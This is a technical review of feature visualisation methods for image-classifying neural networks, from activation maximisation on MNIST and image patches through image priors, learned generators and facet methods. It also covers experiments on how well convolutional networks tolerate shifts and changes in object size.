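The factor s(1 − s) is the slope of the sigmoid. It is largest, at 0.25, when a first-layer unit is halfway between off and on, and close to zero when the unit is almost fully off or on. If all the first-layer units stay near the halfway point, the slopes are nearly equal and the gradient points towards the weighted sum of the filters from any starting image. Every search then ends at the same picture, the one the weighted-filter method gives.

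The networks cannot have been entirely in this regime, since activation maximisation gave sharper patterns than the weighted filters, which seemed to show only parts of those patterns. But a unit can have a single best image even when the slopes differ. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the outputs of two first-layer units whose weights are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the norm of the image is 1. With biases of 0, the only peak is the image (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 1.89. With biases of −4, each first-layer unit stays nearly off unless its pixel is bright, so there are two peaks, (0.99, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.99). Both give an activation of 0.52, while (0.71, 0.71) gives 0.47.

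The number of peaks therefore depends on the weights and biases that the network learned from its training images.

### The failure on larger patches

With patches of 20×20 pixels, activation maximisation no longer converged to a single pattern. The clamped samples for one unit also fell into many groups, and their average was no longer interpretable. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the methods failed because the larger patches had a more complex distribution, whereas MNIST and 12×12 patches are relatively simple to model. They doubted that deep units would still have simple descriptions as images grew larger.

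This comparison is more informative than the one between digits and patches because it stays within natural images. But the report covers it in only one paragraph, without pictures, numbers or the settings of the new networks. It is also unclear whether both kinds of network failed in the search.

The results rule out two simple explanations. Alignment cannot be the only reason for the single patterns, because the 12×12 patches were not centred on anything. Nor can the failure be due only to the number of pixels, since a digit image has 784 and a 20×20 patch has only 400. The variety of the content could plausibly explain all three cases. A 20×20 patch has room for more combinations of edges than a 12×12 patch, while a digit image contains only a few strokes in familiar arrangements. However, Erhan and colleagues did not measure how complex any of the collections were, so their explanation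 remains a conjecture.

A change in the norm could also have contributed. At the same contrast, a 20×20 patch has 20/12 ≈ 1.67 times the norm of a 12×12 patch, and the search rescales its images to the average norm of the collection. In the example with biases of −4, increasing the norm by the same factor, from 0.3 to 0.5, changes the number of peaks from one to two, with the network unchanged. Real networks trained on larger patches would also learn different weights, which could strengthen or cancel this effect. One could test the effect of the norm by varying it in the search while keeping the trained network fixed.

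*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) criticised activation maximisation for requiring a careful choice of starting image and for giving no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the unit's activation the same. The first criticism fits the 2009 failure on larger patches, but not the results on digits and small patches. Erhan and colleagues had acknowledged the second problem in 2010, writing that a single image per unit does not show the whole set of patterns that activate it.

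### Other differences between the two collections

The digits and the 12×12 patches differ in much more than subject matter. The table lists the main differences in Erhan and colleagues' experiments.

| | Digits | Natural patches |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28×28 | 12×12 |
| Training images | 2.5 million | 100,000 |
| Preprocessing | Random deformation | Whitening |
| Input units | Values from 0 to 1 | Gaussian, any value |
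| Settings chosen for | Low classification error | Low reconstruction error |

The settings in the last row include the learning rates, the number of hidden units per layer and, for the autoencoder, the amount of noise. For digits, Erhan and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best classifier after further training with labels, although the pictures show the networks before that training. This choice could have favoured units that help to tell digits apart. The patches had no classes, so they chose the settings that gave the best reconstruction of the input.

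Neither the deformations nor the much larger number of images seems to explain the clean patterns, because Erhan and colleagues reported in 2010 that networks trained on the deformed digits and on ordinary MNIST gave similar visualisations.

The training settings matter more. Erhan and colleagues found that restricted Boltzmann machines learned visibly different features at different learning rates. Other researchers had obtained clean local edges from such machines, but in the 2009 experiments the settings that produced these edges never had the lowest reconstruction error. The first layer of the deep belief net therefore lacked clean edges partly because Erhan and colleagues chose settings by reconstruction error, and not only because it was trained on natural patches.

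Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained networks on the same kind of patches with and without the penalty on active units. Ordinary machines could sometimes learn edges after long training with suitable settings. But only 2% of the second-layer units in the ordinary network responded most strongly to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 17% in the network with the penalty and 22% of cells in the monkey visual cortex. Someone comparing the ordinary network with one trained on digits might have concluded that natural patches do not produce corner detectors, when the training method was the cause.

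The training method also affects how readable the pictures are for digits. In 2010, Erhan and colleagues trained some networks on labelled digits without first training each layer on unlabelled images. The first-layer filters still looked like local features, but the patterns in the second and third layers were much harder to interpret. Simple, aligned images therefore do not guarantee clear pictures of deeper units.

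These comparisons of picture quality all rely on visual judgement. Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure for comparing the three methods, and they describe activation maximisation's results as more interesting and sharper. They also had no control condition to show how interpretable a picture would look if it did not come from a single unit.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) provides such a control for top-activating images by comparing single units with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. On MNIST, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit, such as a similar stroke in the same place. A clear feature shared by a unit's top images is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a special role. This result shows why the 2009 pictures needed a similar comparison,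 but the experiment used real digits rather than synthesised images, so it does not show that activation maximisation would give equally clear pictures for random directions.

### Weighted filters on larger photographs

Despite the failure on 20×20 patches, Erhan and colleagues expected convolutional networks to allow good visualisations for large images. Also in 2009, Lee, Grosse and colleagues tested such a network in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. After each convolutional layer, the network kept only a summary of each small block of activations, which made deeper units less sensitive to small shifts.

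The researchers pictured deeper units as weighted sums of lower-layer filters, as in the 2008 work. On MNIST, the first layer learned strokes and the second learned larger parts of digits. On photographs of natural scenes, the first layer learned edges, and many second-layer units responded to contours and corners. They then trained a second and a third layer on up to 100 unlabelled photographs of a single kind of object, such as faces, cars or chairs. The second-layer pictures showed parts of these objects, and the third-layer pictures showed larger combinations of parts.

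Lee and colleagues also measured how well individual units distinguished faces from motorbikes and cars, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the network trained on faces, units averaged 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. These scores support what the pictures show without relying on visual judgement.

Clear pictures of deeper units are therefore possible for images much larger than 20×20 pixels. But most of the object pictures came from networks whose upper layers were trained on only one kind of object. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on a mix of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes, some second-layer units learned parts that several of the categories share, while the third layer was more specific to individual objects. The weighted-filter method also produces one picture per unit, however many patterns activate it, so it could not have shown the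 multiple patterns that Erhan and colleagues found with larger patches.

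## Synthesised images for units trained on large, varied photographs

After 2012, most researchers worked with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. CaffeNet, a common example, takes 227×227-pixel images, which have about 129 times as many pixels as the 20×20 patches on which the 2009 methods had failed. Plain gradient ascent failed on these networks too, but it produced noise instead of several patterns for one unit.

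### Gradient ascent without a prior

In a typical example from their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and changed them to increase the activation of CaffeNet's output unit for bell peppers. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but people see only fine, coloured noise. If the search starts from a photograph instead, changes so small that the picture looks almost the same can be enough to make the network classify a school bus as an ostrich.

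In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) describe networks trained on natural images as essentially "unspecified" outside those images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so fine noise lies close to the unused directions that Melamed and colleagues studied. The gradient may often lead there.

A very high activation therefore does not mean that an image is typical. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* examines a model of brain responses in which synthesised images activate the face region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face.

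The noise can also come from the search itself, not just the training images. An inactive ReLU unit has a slope of zero, so the gradient contains no information about how to activate it. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) showed in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* that gradient ascent misses the best image even for simple functions built from ReLUs. When they gave inactive units a slope during the gradient calculation only, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the search reached significantly higher activations.

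A related change can also make the pictures recognisable. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replaced the abrupt on-off switch of ReLUs with a gradual one when calculating the gradient. They altered ordinary photographs in ten steps towards a chosen class of ResNet50, a 50-layer network. The usual gradient mostly added noise, while the softened one added recognisable parts, such as the neck and beak of an ostrich, without any image prior. Both gradients came from the same network, so its weights must already have contained this information. However, the experiment covered only output units, and the starting photographs already provided a natural background.

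### Image priors made by hand

The usual remedy for noise is an image prior. Every prior is based on an assumption about images, and the search cannot easily produce a picture that violates it, even if that picture would best represent the unit.

Norm penalties assume that extreme pixel values are rare. Mahendran and Vedaldi subtract the average colour and use a penalty of the form

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left(\frac{|x_p|}{B}\right)^{6}$$

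where P is the number of pixels, |x_p| is the strength of pixel p and B is the typical strength. A pixel of typical strength adds 1 to the sum, and a pixel twice as strong adds 64. The fixed norm of 2009 limited only the image as a whole, so a few pixels could still become very bright. Mahendran and Vedaldi also set an absolute limit of 2B, but this limit alone left many pixels saturated.

Blurring the image slightly after every step assumes that neighbouring pixels are similar. This suppresses noise, but it also removes real edges, which many units respond to. Total variation is a more selective penalty. It adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below:

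$$\sum_p \left(d_{\text{right}}^2 + d_{\text{down}}^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

When brightness changes from 0 to 1 along a row, the total variation penalty with β = 1 is 1, whether the change happens in one jump or in four steps of 0.25. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.25 for the four steps, which favours gradual changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 produced isolated spikes when they reconstructed photographs from a network's activations. Raising β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the image. With either value, the penalty favours images made of smooth regions with few boundaries, so it suits a bell pepper better than fur or grass.

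Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the picture has to activate the unit in slightly different positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures for an output unit that detects tree frogs. They attribute this to the early layers, which sample the image coarsely and would otherwise pass an uneven gradient back to the pixels. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) judged the pictures made with total variation alone to be just as good as those with added jitter.

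Random rotation and rescaling work the same way as jitter. All three are based on the assumption that small changes in position, angle or size should not affect the unit's response. This may be wrong for units trained on aligned images, and jitter would tend to hide their dependence on exact position. These older priors are still in use. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines a norm penalty, total variation, and random shifts, rotations and rescaling.

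Even with such priors, pictures for ImageNet networks often contained scattered fragments, such as several pieces of shiny green pepper. The network may have learned only local parts of the object. Another possibility is that a search that changes individual pixels adds another fragment more easily than it completes a whole pepper.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reduced the repetition by first producing a blurry object in the middle of the image and then updating the central pixels more often than those at the edge. They note that the resulting pictures look more like the training photographs, which tend to show one central object. But the method places the object in the centre, so these pictures are not evidence that the unit responds more strongly to centred objects.

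In 2023, a different kind of prior made large networks easier to visualise. It treats the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fix the magnitudes r at their average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and let the search change only the phases φ:

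$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

F⁻¹ means adding the waves back together to form an image. MACO needs only two further aids, random crops and added noise, while an earlier method by Olah and colleagues used about a dozen transformations.

MACO can still place edges freely, because edges depend on phases, as Olshausen and Field's experiment with shifted waves showed. But it cannot change the overall amount of fine detail. It also cannot produce a pure grating, which is a single wave, even for a unit that responds best to gratings.

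Fel and colleagues developed MACO because Olah's method produced images with far too much fine detail when applied to a vision transformer. They did not see this excess with older networks such as LeNet or VGG. VGG was also trained on ImageNet photographs, so varied training images alone do not explain the excess.

### Learned generators

Hand-made priors describe only simple properties of photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) instead used a generator trained on ImageNet.

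To train the generator, CaffeNet first converted each photograph into a code of 4,096 numbers, the output of its first fully connected layer. The generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from this code alone. Its training rewarded matching both the original pixels and the features that part of CaffeNet computes from them. A third network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and the generator also learned to produce reconstructions that the discriminator would classify as real.

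To visualise a unit, Nguyen and colleagues freeze all the weights and search for the best code y instead of the best pixels:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big(h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y\rVert\big)$$

where G(y) is the generated image, h is the unit's activation and λ is a small constant, 0.005. They also keep each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs, which greatly improves the pictures.

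The synthesised images looked far more realistic than earlier visualisations. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit.

Whether a synthesised image shows one whole object also depends partly on the generator. For the same network, CaffeNet, generators that worked from the codes of convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while the one that worked from the codes of a fully connected layer produced coherent objects.

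#### Networks trained on other images

Nguyen and colleagues applied the ImageNet generator to an AlexNet trained on 205 scene classes from Places. The pictures for its output units showed recognisable scenes, although ImageNet mostly contains photographs of objects. For hidden units in the fifth layer, the pictures matched the labels people had given to the regions of real photographs that activated those units most strongly. The pictures for one unit labelled "TV screen" also showed people on television. The generator can therefore produce more than typical ImageNet compositions.

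The results were less sharp for a network trained on 13,320 videos of 101 human actions. The difference in images could be the reason, but this network also had a heavily modified architecture. Picture quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet, and fell further for ResNet50, whose architecture is less like CaffeNet's. The video experiment therefore cannot show how much the generator's training images limited the result.

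#### How much the generator adds

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the natural colours and coherent objects in the synthesised images came from the units or from the generator. They trained three new networks on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered versions, which were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, recoloured for another and blurred for the third. With the same generator as before, the images synthesised for units of altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours and blurred details, while those for units of ordinary classes often looked normal.

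This is good evidence that the generator does not make every picture look like an ordinary photograph. It is weaker evidence about properties that don't affect a unit's response, such as the number of dogs, which may still come from the generator's own training images.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested why some classes gave only patches of texture or an object at the side of the picture. They took five such classes, including school bus and tabby cat, and moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a typical pose into new classes. After they trained a network on all 1,005 classes, the images synthesised for the new classes' units showed whole buses and standing cats. How uniform the training photographs were therefore affected the images, even though the generator stayed the same.

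However, only 2% of the roughly 1,300 school bus photographs, about 26, qualified for the new class, and Nguyen and colleagues made altered copies to bring it up to the usual size. The photographs in the new class therefore varied much less in every respect, including pose. The share of typical poses also does not fully predict how good the pictures are, since it was 18% for cups, which had given poor pictures, and 19% for joysticks, which had often given good ones.

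The generator also draws human and animal faces poorly, so a unit that detects faces may appear to detect something else. Fel and colleagues object to learned generators in general because viewers cannot tell which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

### Several facets for one unit

A synthesised image can look realistic but omit some of what a unit responds to. For example, the ImageNet class "grocery store" includes both shopfronts and rows of fruit, so a search for the single image that most strongly activates the unit for that class may produce a mixture of the two or only one of them.

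Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune began separate searches from different kinds of photograph. For an output unit, they took all the training photographs of its class and recorded a late layer's 4,096 activations for each. They reduced these to 50 numbers and then to two, and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest to its centre and started activation maximisation from this blurred average, with total variation and jitter as priors. For a hidden unit, they instead clustered the 1,000 validation images (or patches) that activated it most.

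The images synthesised for the bell pepper unit included single red peppers, groups of peppers and green peppers on the plant. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune saw no clear facets for hidden units in the first two layers. From the third layer on, a unit's facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they also differed in the number and kind of objects. One unit in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggests that it detects things underwater. The published examples were chosen by hand, so they do not show how common such units are.

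The method also cannot count facets, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance. The different starting images could create differences that do not affect the unit's activation, such as the colour of the background. To examine the influence of the starting image, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started searches from blends of two photographs from different clusters. The search usually converged on one kind of image, keeping its general colours and changing the details. But sometimes different starting images led to the same kind of result. Images of stuffed and cut-open peppers both led to whole peppers, and for one hidden unit, a photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog.

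*Diverse feature visualizations* (2018) describes a search that does not need clusters of photographs. It optimises a batch of images together so that each activates the unit strongly and all differ as much as possible. Besides the units mentioned earlier that tolerate shifted stripes, the search found early units of VGG-19 that tolerate small local distortions. The corresponding layers of ResNet50 behaved differently, although both networks were trained on ImageNet. Early units can therefore have invariances too subtle to appear as separate clusters of photographs, and these invariances depend partly on the architecture.

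Any search for diverse images requires a measure of difference. Two shifted copies of the same stripes differ greatly when compared by pixels, while a red and a green pepper may hardly differ when compared by outline. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that it is not obvious which measure to use or how different the images should be.

### Recent work on invariances

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze, which starts from the synthesised image that activates a unit most. It then searches for images that differ as much as possible from this one, as measured in a layer chosen as part of the experiment, while keeping the unit's activation close to its original value. The search tries many variations and keeps the best, so it does not need gradients.

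Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of a ResNet50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Measured in pixels, the new images differed more from the originals than two ImageNet photographs typically differ from each other, but activation fell by only 34% on average. Strong rotations, shifts and rescaling altered the pixels less but reduced activation considerably more, so the units were not especially tolerant of changes in position and size. ImageNet's loose alignment could be one reason, but they did not vary the training images.

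The kind of invariance found depended on the layer used to measure differences between the synthesised images. When differences were measured in pixels, the images varied mainly in brightness and contrast. Using a middle layer produced changes in texture and colour, and using a late layer produced changes in viewpoint or the number of objects. One unit can thus tolerate several kinds of change, and each measure reveals only some of them.

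Stretch-and-Squeeze also relies on a generator trained on natural images. Tausani and colleagues note that the method's images lack the fine patterns usually found in synthesised images for standard networks, which suggests that the generator strongly restricts the search. The method could therefore miss an invariance to patterns that the generator cannot produce. They also used the method to produce images for hidden units, but they compared layers in detail only for output units.

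*Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) visualises units of a vision transformer and of a ResNet50 trained without labels. Its method compresses a photograph into a short code, then changes the code to increase a unit's activation, while a penalty keeps the code close to typical values. The original photograph remains visible in the result, so a viewer can compare the two to see what changed.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

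In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) choose 50 reference photographs and search for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers of the network, instead of searching for the highest activation.

For example, a channel that detects dogs' ears might have activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four positions in a photograph with one ear. A synthesised picture full of ears might give 4, 4, 4 and 4. VITAL sorts both lists and takes the average squared difference, which is (16 + 16 + 16 + 0)/4 = 12. A picture with one ear in a different position would give 4, 0, 0 and 0, which matches the photograph's list once sorted, so the difference would be zero. The method therefore discourages repeated fragments without requiring the picture to copy the photographs' layout.

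For an output unit, the reference photographs come from the unit's class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different training photograph. VITAL also weights every activation by its estimated influence on the unit, so that background such as the grass behind a bird does not appear in the picture of a unit that detects beaks.

CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognised the intended class in 67% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet50 and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also compared synthesised pictures for 90 hidden units with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. MACO's picture gave the higher activation in only about 26% of comparisons, and VITAL's in 56%. An image prior can therefore keep a synthesised picture's activation well below that of real photographs, in which case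 the picture is not the image that activates the unit most.

VITAL depends heavily on its reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues measured this by adding photographs of other classes to the reference set for ResNet50's output units.

| Photographs from other classes | Intended class recognised by CLIP | Intended class recognised by ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 99.97% |
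| 10 | 56.2% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 47.3% | 99.9% |

The pictures became less recognisable to CLIP, but ResNet50 still assigned almost all of them to the intended class. Checking the visualised network's response therefore does not reveal when unsuitable reference photographs have distorted a picture.

Because of this dependence, VITAL and top-activating images are not independent checks on what a hidden unit responds to. If the probe set lacks something that activates the unit, VITAL will probably miss it too. The method can still separate unrelated facets of a unit. Görgün and colleagues clustered the patches that activated one channel of ResNet50 and obtained separate pictures of a mattress and a racing car.

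*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also tries to reduce the influence of the prior. It criticises hand-made priors for introducing outside biases, and methods that search for a text prompt and generate an image from it, because a prompt cannot hold all the information in an image. This loss is particularly serious for hidden units, which may respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

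### The 2009 conjecture in hindsight

Erhan and colleagues doubted that deep units would have simple descriptions once images became larger. The work on facets largely supports them, since many deep units in ImageNet networks respond to several kinds of image. But their test for simplicity, whether different starts lead to the same pattern, turned out to be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that in networks trained on photographs, random starts often give similar pictures even for units with several facets. The fact that different starts led to the same pattern in the 2009 digit experiments therefore does not prove that those units responded to only one pattern.

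It is less clear whether the variety of the photographs caused the change. The 2009 networks had fully connected layers and sigmoid units, and learned without labels. CaffeNet has convolutional layers and ReLUs, and it learned from labels that group very different photographs together. An output unit for grocery stores, for example, has to respond to both fruit and shopfronts.

The differences between VGG, ResNet50 and vision transformers show that architecture affects visualisations even when networks learn from similar photographs. The pictures of whole buses and standing cats are the most direct evidence that training images also affect them, because the architecture and the generator stayed the same. But these pictures come from output units rather than hidden units, and the new classes differed from the old ones in both pose and variety.

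## Experiments that change where objects lie and how large they are

A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, but experiments show that it often fails to recognise objects that have been moved or resized. A network trained on objects in one position or of one size can lose most of its accuracy when the position or size changes, though varied training images largely prevent this. Most of these experiments measure the network's answers and do not visualise hidden units, so their consequences for visualisation are inferred.

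### Equivariance, invariance and subsampling

A function f is equivariant to a shift g if shifting the image shifts the output in the same way. It is invariant if shifting the image leaves the output unchanged:

$$f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) \quad \text{(equivariant)}, \qquad f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{(invariant)}$$

Apart from effects at the border, the activation map of a convolutional filter is equivariant to translation. Its maximum and average are invariant, because neither depends on where in the map the activations lie. But most networks also subsample to save time, for example by computing some filters only at every second position. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) shows the effect of subsampling with a filter of weights (1, 0, 1) and a one-dimensional image.

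| Image | Filter at every position | Filter at every second position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 |

Without subsampling, the highest value is always 2. With subsampling, it is 1 for the first image, 2 after a shift of one pixel and 1 again after a shift of two. A researcher who ranks images by this value would therefore rank two copies of the same pattern differently. Only shifts by a multiple of the step between positions leave the values unchanged, and the steps of successive layers multiply together. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined step for InceptionResNetV2 at 60 pixels in each direction, so only one in 3,600 shifts leaves the values exactly unchanged.

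Blurring a map before subsampling helps units tolerate shifts by making neighbouring values more similar, but a ReLU can undo this benefit. In an example by Azulay and Weiss, blurring turns a single bright pixel into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Depending on the pixel's position, subsampling keeps either 4 and 4 or 1, 6 and 1. Both sets add up to 8, but a ReLU with a bias of −5 outputs only zeros for the first and one positive value for the second. Whether a unit tolerates shifts therefore depends on its learned weights and biases as well as on the architecture.

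The image collection also affects how well a network design tolerates shifts. Mouton and colleagues trained small networks with max pooling, which replaces each activation with the highest one in a small window. On the digits of MNIST, subsampling made the network's outputs before and after a shift more similar, even with 2×2 windows. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, subsampling by a factor of two with the same windows lowered the similarity from 0.63 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of outputs. Subsampling helped consistently only with larger windows. Mouton and colleagues attribute the difference to neighbouring pixels, which are more alike in images of digits.

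### One-pixel changes to photographs

Azulay and Weiss showed 1,000 photographs to six networks trained on ImageNet, each photograph in two versions that differed by one pixel in position or size. In one test, they cut a random square from the photograph, as in training, and moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224×224 pixels and moved the photograph by one pixel. One version of ResNet50 changed its top answer for 14% of photographs in the first test and 29% in the second. A separately trained version changed its top answer for 6% and 20%. People cannot see the difference between the two images. Azulay and Weiss did not search for shifts that would mislead the networks.

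This sensitivity is surprising because random cropping during training varies the position and size of the objects in each photograph. Azulay and Weiss attribute it to photographers' bias, the tendency to photograph objects in typical positions and at typical sizes. They marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. A network can classify such photographs correctly even if it tolerates only small shifts.

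To test this explanation, they varied the size of the photographs on the larger background. At about 220 pixels, close to the usual input size, a one-pixel change altered the top answer in roughly 10% of cases. At about 100 pixels, it did so in roughly 30% of cases for the more modern networks. This test alone is not conclusive, because one pixel is a larger fraction of a small object than of a large one.

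A second test avoids that problem by using ordinary crops throughout. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each photograph was by comparing its activations in a late layer of ResNet50 with those of the ten most similar training photographs. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical photographs, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. The probability of the top class also changed more for atypical photographs, so near-ties between two classes don't fully explain the effect. However, atypical photographs often showed a distant dog among several other objects, so they differed in clutter as well as position and size.

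Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the activations of different layers. One-pixel shifts changed fewer than 5% of the answers for early layers, but the rate rose in later layers. Deep units may therefore depend more on exact position than early ones, although each classifier combines many units, so these results do not show how any single unit behaves.

With blur added before subsampling, the rate for shrunken photographs was still about 15%. On CIFAR-10, a network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for objects smaller than any in its training images. It was also about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. Because its architecture made it invariant, it did not have to learn invariance from the training images.

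### Training on objects in one place

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021), Biscione and Bowers tested much larger shifts. They trained networks to recognise 50×50-pixel items, such as digits, clothes and drawings of solid objects, placed halfway up the left edge of a black 224×224-pixel canvas. They then tested the networks on the same items all over the canvas, so any loss of accuracy must be due to position.

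Most networks that started from random weights recognised the items only near the trained position. Networks first trained to classify ImageNet photographs did better in every comparison. With handwritten letters, a VGG16 trained from scratch reached 5% accuracy across the canvas, near the 3.8% expected from guessing, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 84%. DenseNet-121 did well on most datasets even without pretraining. Averaging each feature map over all positions before classification raised VGG16 to 98%, but ResNet-50, which also does this, had high accuracy at some positions and low at others, in a checkerboard pattern typical of subsampling.

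Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet pretraining helped because random crops move the objects around, so they replaced the photographs with simple items at random positions. A VGG16 pretrained on shifted letters and then trained on digits in one position recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy. Varied positions can therefore teach a network to tolerate shifts even when the images are as simple as MNIST. But pretraining on ten fixed drawings gave poor results on all other datasets.

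Further training in one place could partly undo this. Networks that had reached at least 95% accuracy on shifted images of solid objects fell to about 80% after more training on the same kind of images in one place. To check whether the hidden layers had changed, Biscione and Bowers compared activations in the layer before the output:

$$I = \frac{T - U}{1 - U}$$

T is the average similarity between the activations for an item and for a shifted copy of it, and U is the average similarity for two different items in the same two places. If T is 0.9 and U is 0.6, I is 0.75. Without subtracting U, a layer that responds almost identically to everything would seem perfectly invariant.

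In networks with random weights, the measure I was almost always below 0.2. After training on shifted items, it averaged 0.83 for collections the network had not yet learned, and it fell again after training on items in one place. Unlike accuracy, this measure concerns hidden units directly. But it covers a whole layer, so a few units that respond at only one place could go unnoticed among many that tolerate shifts.

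Objects also have to vary in position within each class. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained VGG16 with two letters in each, so the training images covered the canvas but no letter moved far. The network recognised each letter only in its own area. In another experiment, 25 letters appeared everywhere and Z appeared only in the upper right quarter. The network learned to recognise the other letters across the canvas but did not recognise a Z outside that quarter. The hidden units may still have responded to a Z elsewhere, with the last layers treating its position as evidence against the letter, but accuracy alone cannot show whether this happened.

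These results only partly agree with those of Azulay and Weiss, who found that training with random shifts mainly helped with images similar to the training images. Shifted letters and shifted digits are quite similar, which may explain part of the difference. A network can also tolerate large shifts on average and still change its prediction after some one-pixel shifts.

### Digits in the centre and near the edges

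*Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* compares networks trained on central objects with networks trained on peripheral ones. Szabó and Horváth pasted MNIST digits onto ImageNet photographs and trained U-nets, which label every pixel, to find and classify the digits. They trained five networks on digits in the central 30% of the image's width and height, and five on digits outside the central 70%. No digit was cut off.

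| Training position | Loss on central digits | Loss on digits near the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.0004 | 6.97 |
| Near the edges | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |

Networks trained on objects in the centre had a loss more than 16,000 times as high near the edges as in the centre, while networks trained near the edges did nearly as well in the centre. The ratio is so large partly because the loss at familiar positions was almost zero, but the asymmetry is clear. Szabó and Horváth suspect that the cause is the zeros that convolutional layers add around the border, which affect activations near the edges. Training only on central objects does not teach a network to compensate for these effects.

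Szabó and Horváth found a similar failure on photographs. When they shifted 100 ImageNet photographs until the object touched the border, the accuracy of three standard networks was only 3% to 7%, compared with 71% to 75% on the ordinary test set. Networks retrained with random shifts of up to a quarter of the image reached 61% to 66% on the shifted photographs. *ImageNet-Hard* reported a loss of only a few percentage points for off-centre crops, but the two tests differ considerably. A crop can still contain most of a large object in a natural setting, whereas Szabó and Horváth moved whole photographs and filled the gap with the part that had left the frame on the other side. They argue that this unnatural join was not the main problem, because smaller shifts produced it too and hardly changed the networks' answers.

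### Training on objects of one size

Convolution is not equivariant to changes in size. Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014), in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a filter that detects a V, which responds strongly to a V of its own size but weakly to a much larger or smaller one. To recognise the shape at several sizes, an ordinary network has to learn several filters, each from its own examples.

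Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) rescaled MNIST digits and placed them in images of 112×112 pixels for the MNIST Large Scale experiments in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*. They trained an ordinary network with eight convolutional layers on digits of one size and tested it on others. They also trained a network called FovMax, which applies the same weights to 17 rescaled copies of each image and keeps the highest score for each class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where size 1 is the size of the original digits.

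| Network and training size | Test size 0.5 | Test size 1 | Test size 2 | Test size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, size 1 | 61.8 | 99.3 | 36.8 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary, size 2 | 14.4 | 53.6 | 99.4 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary, size 4 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 44.9 | 99.4 |
| Ordinary, sizes 1 to 4 | 67.3 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
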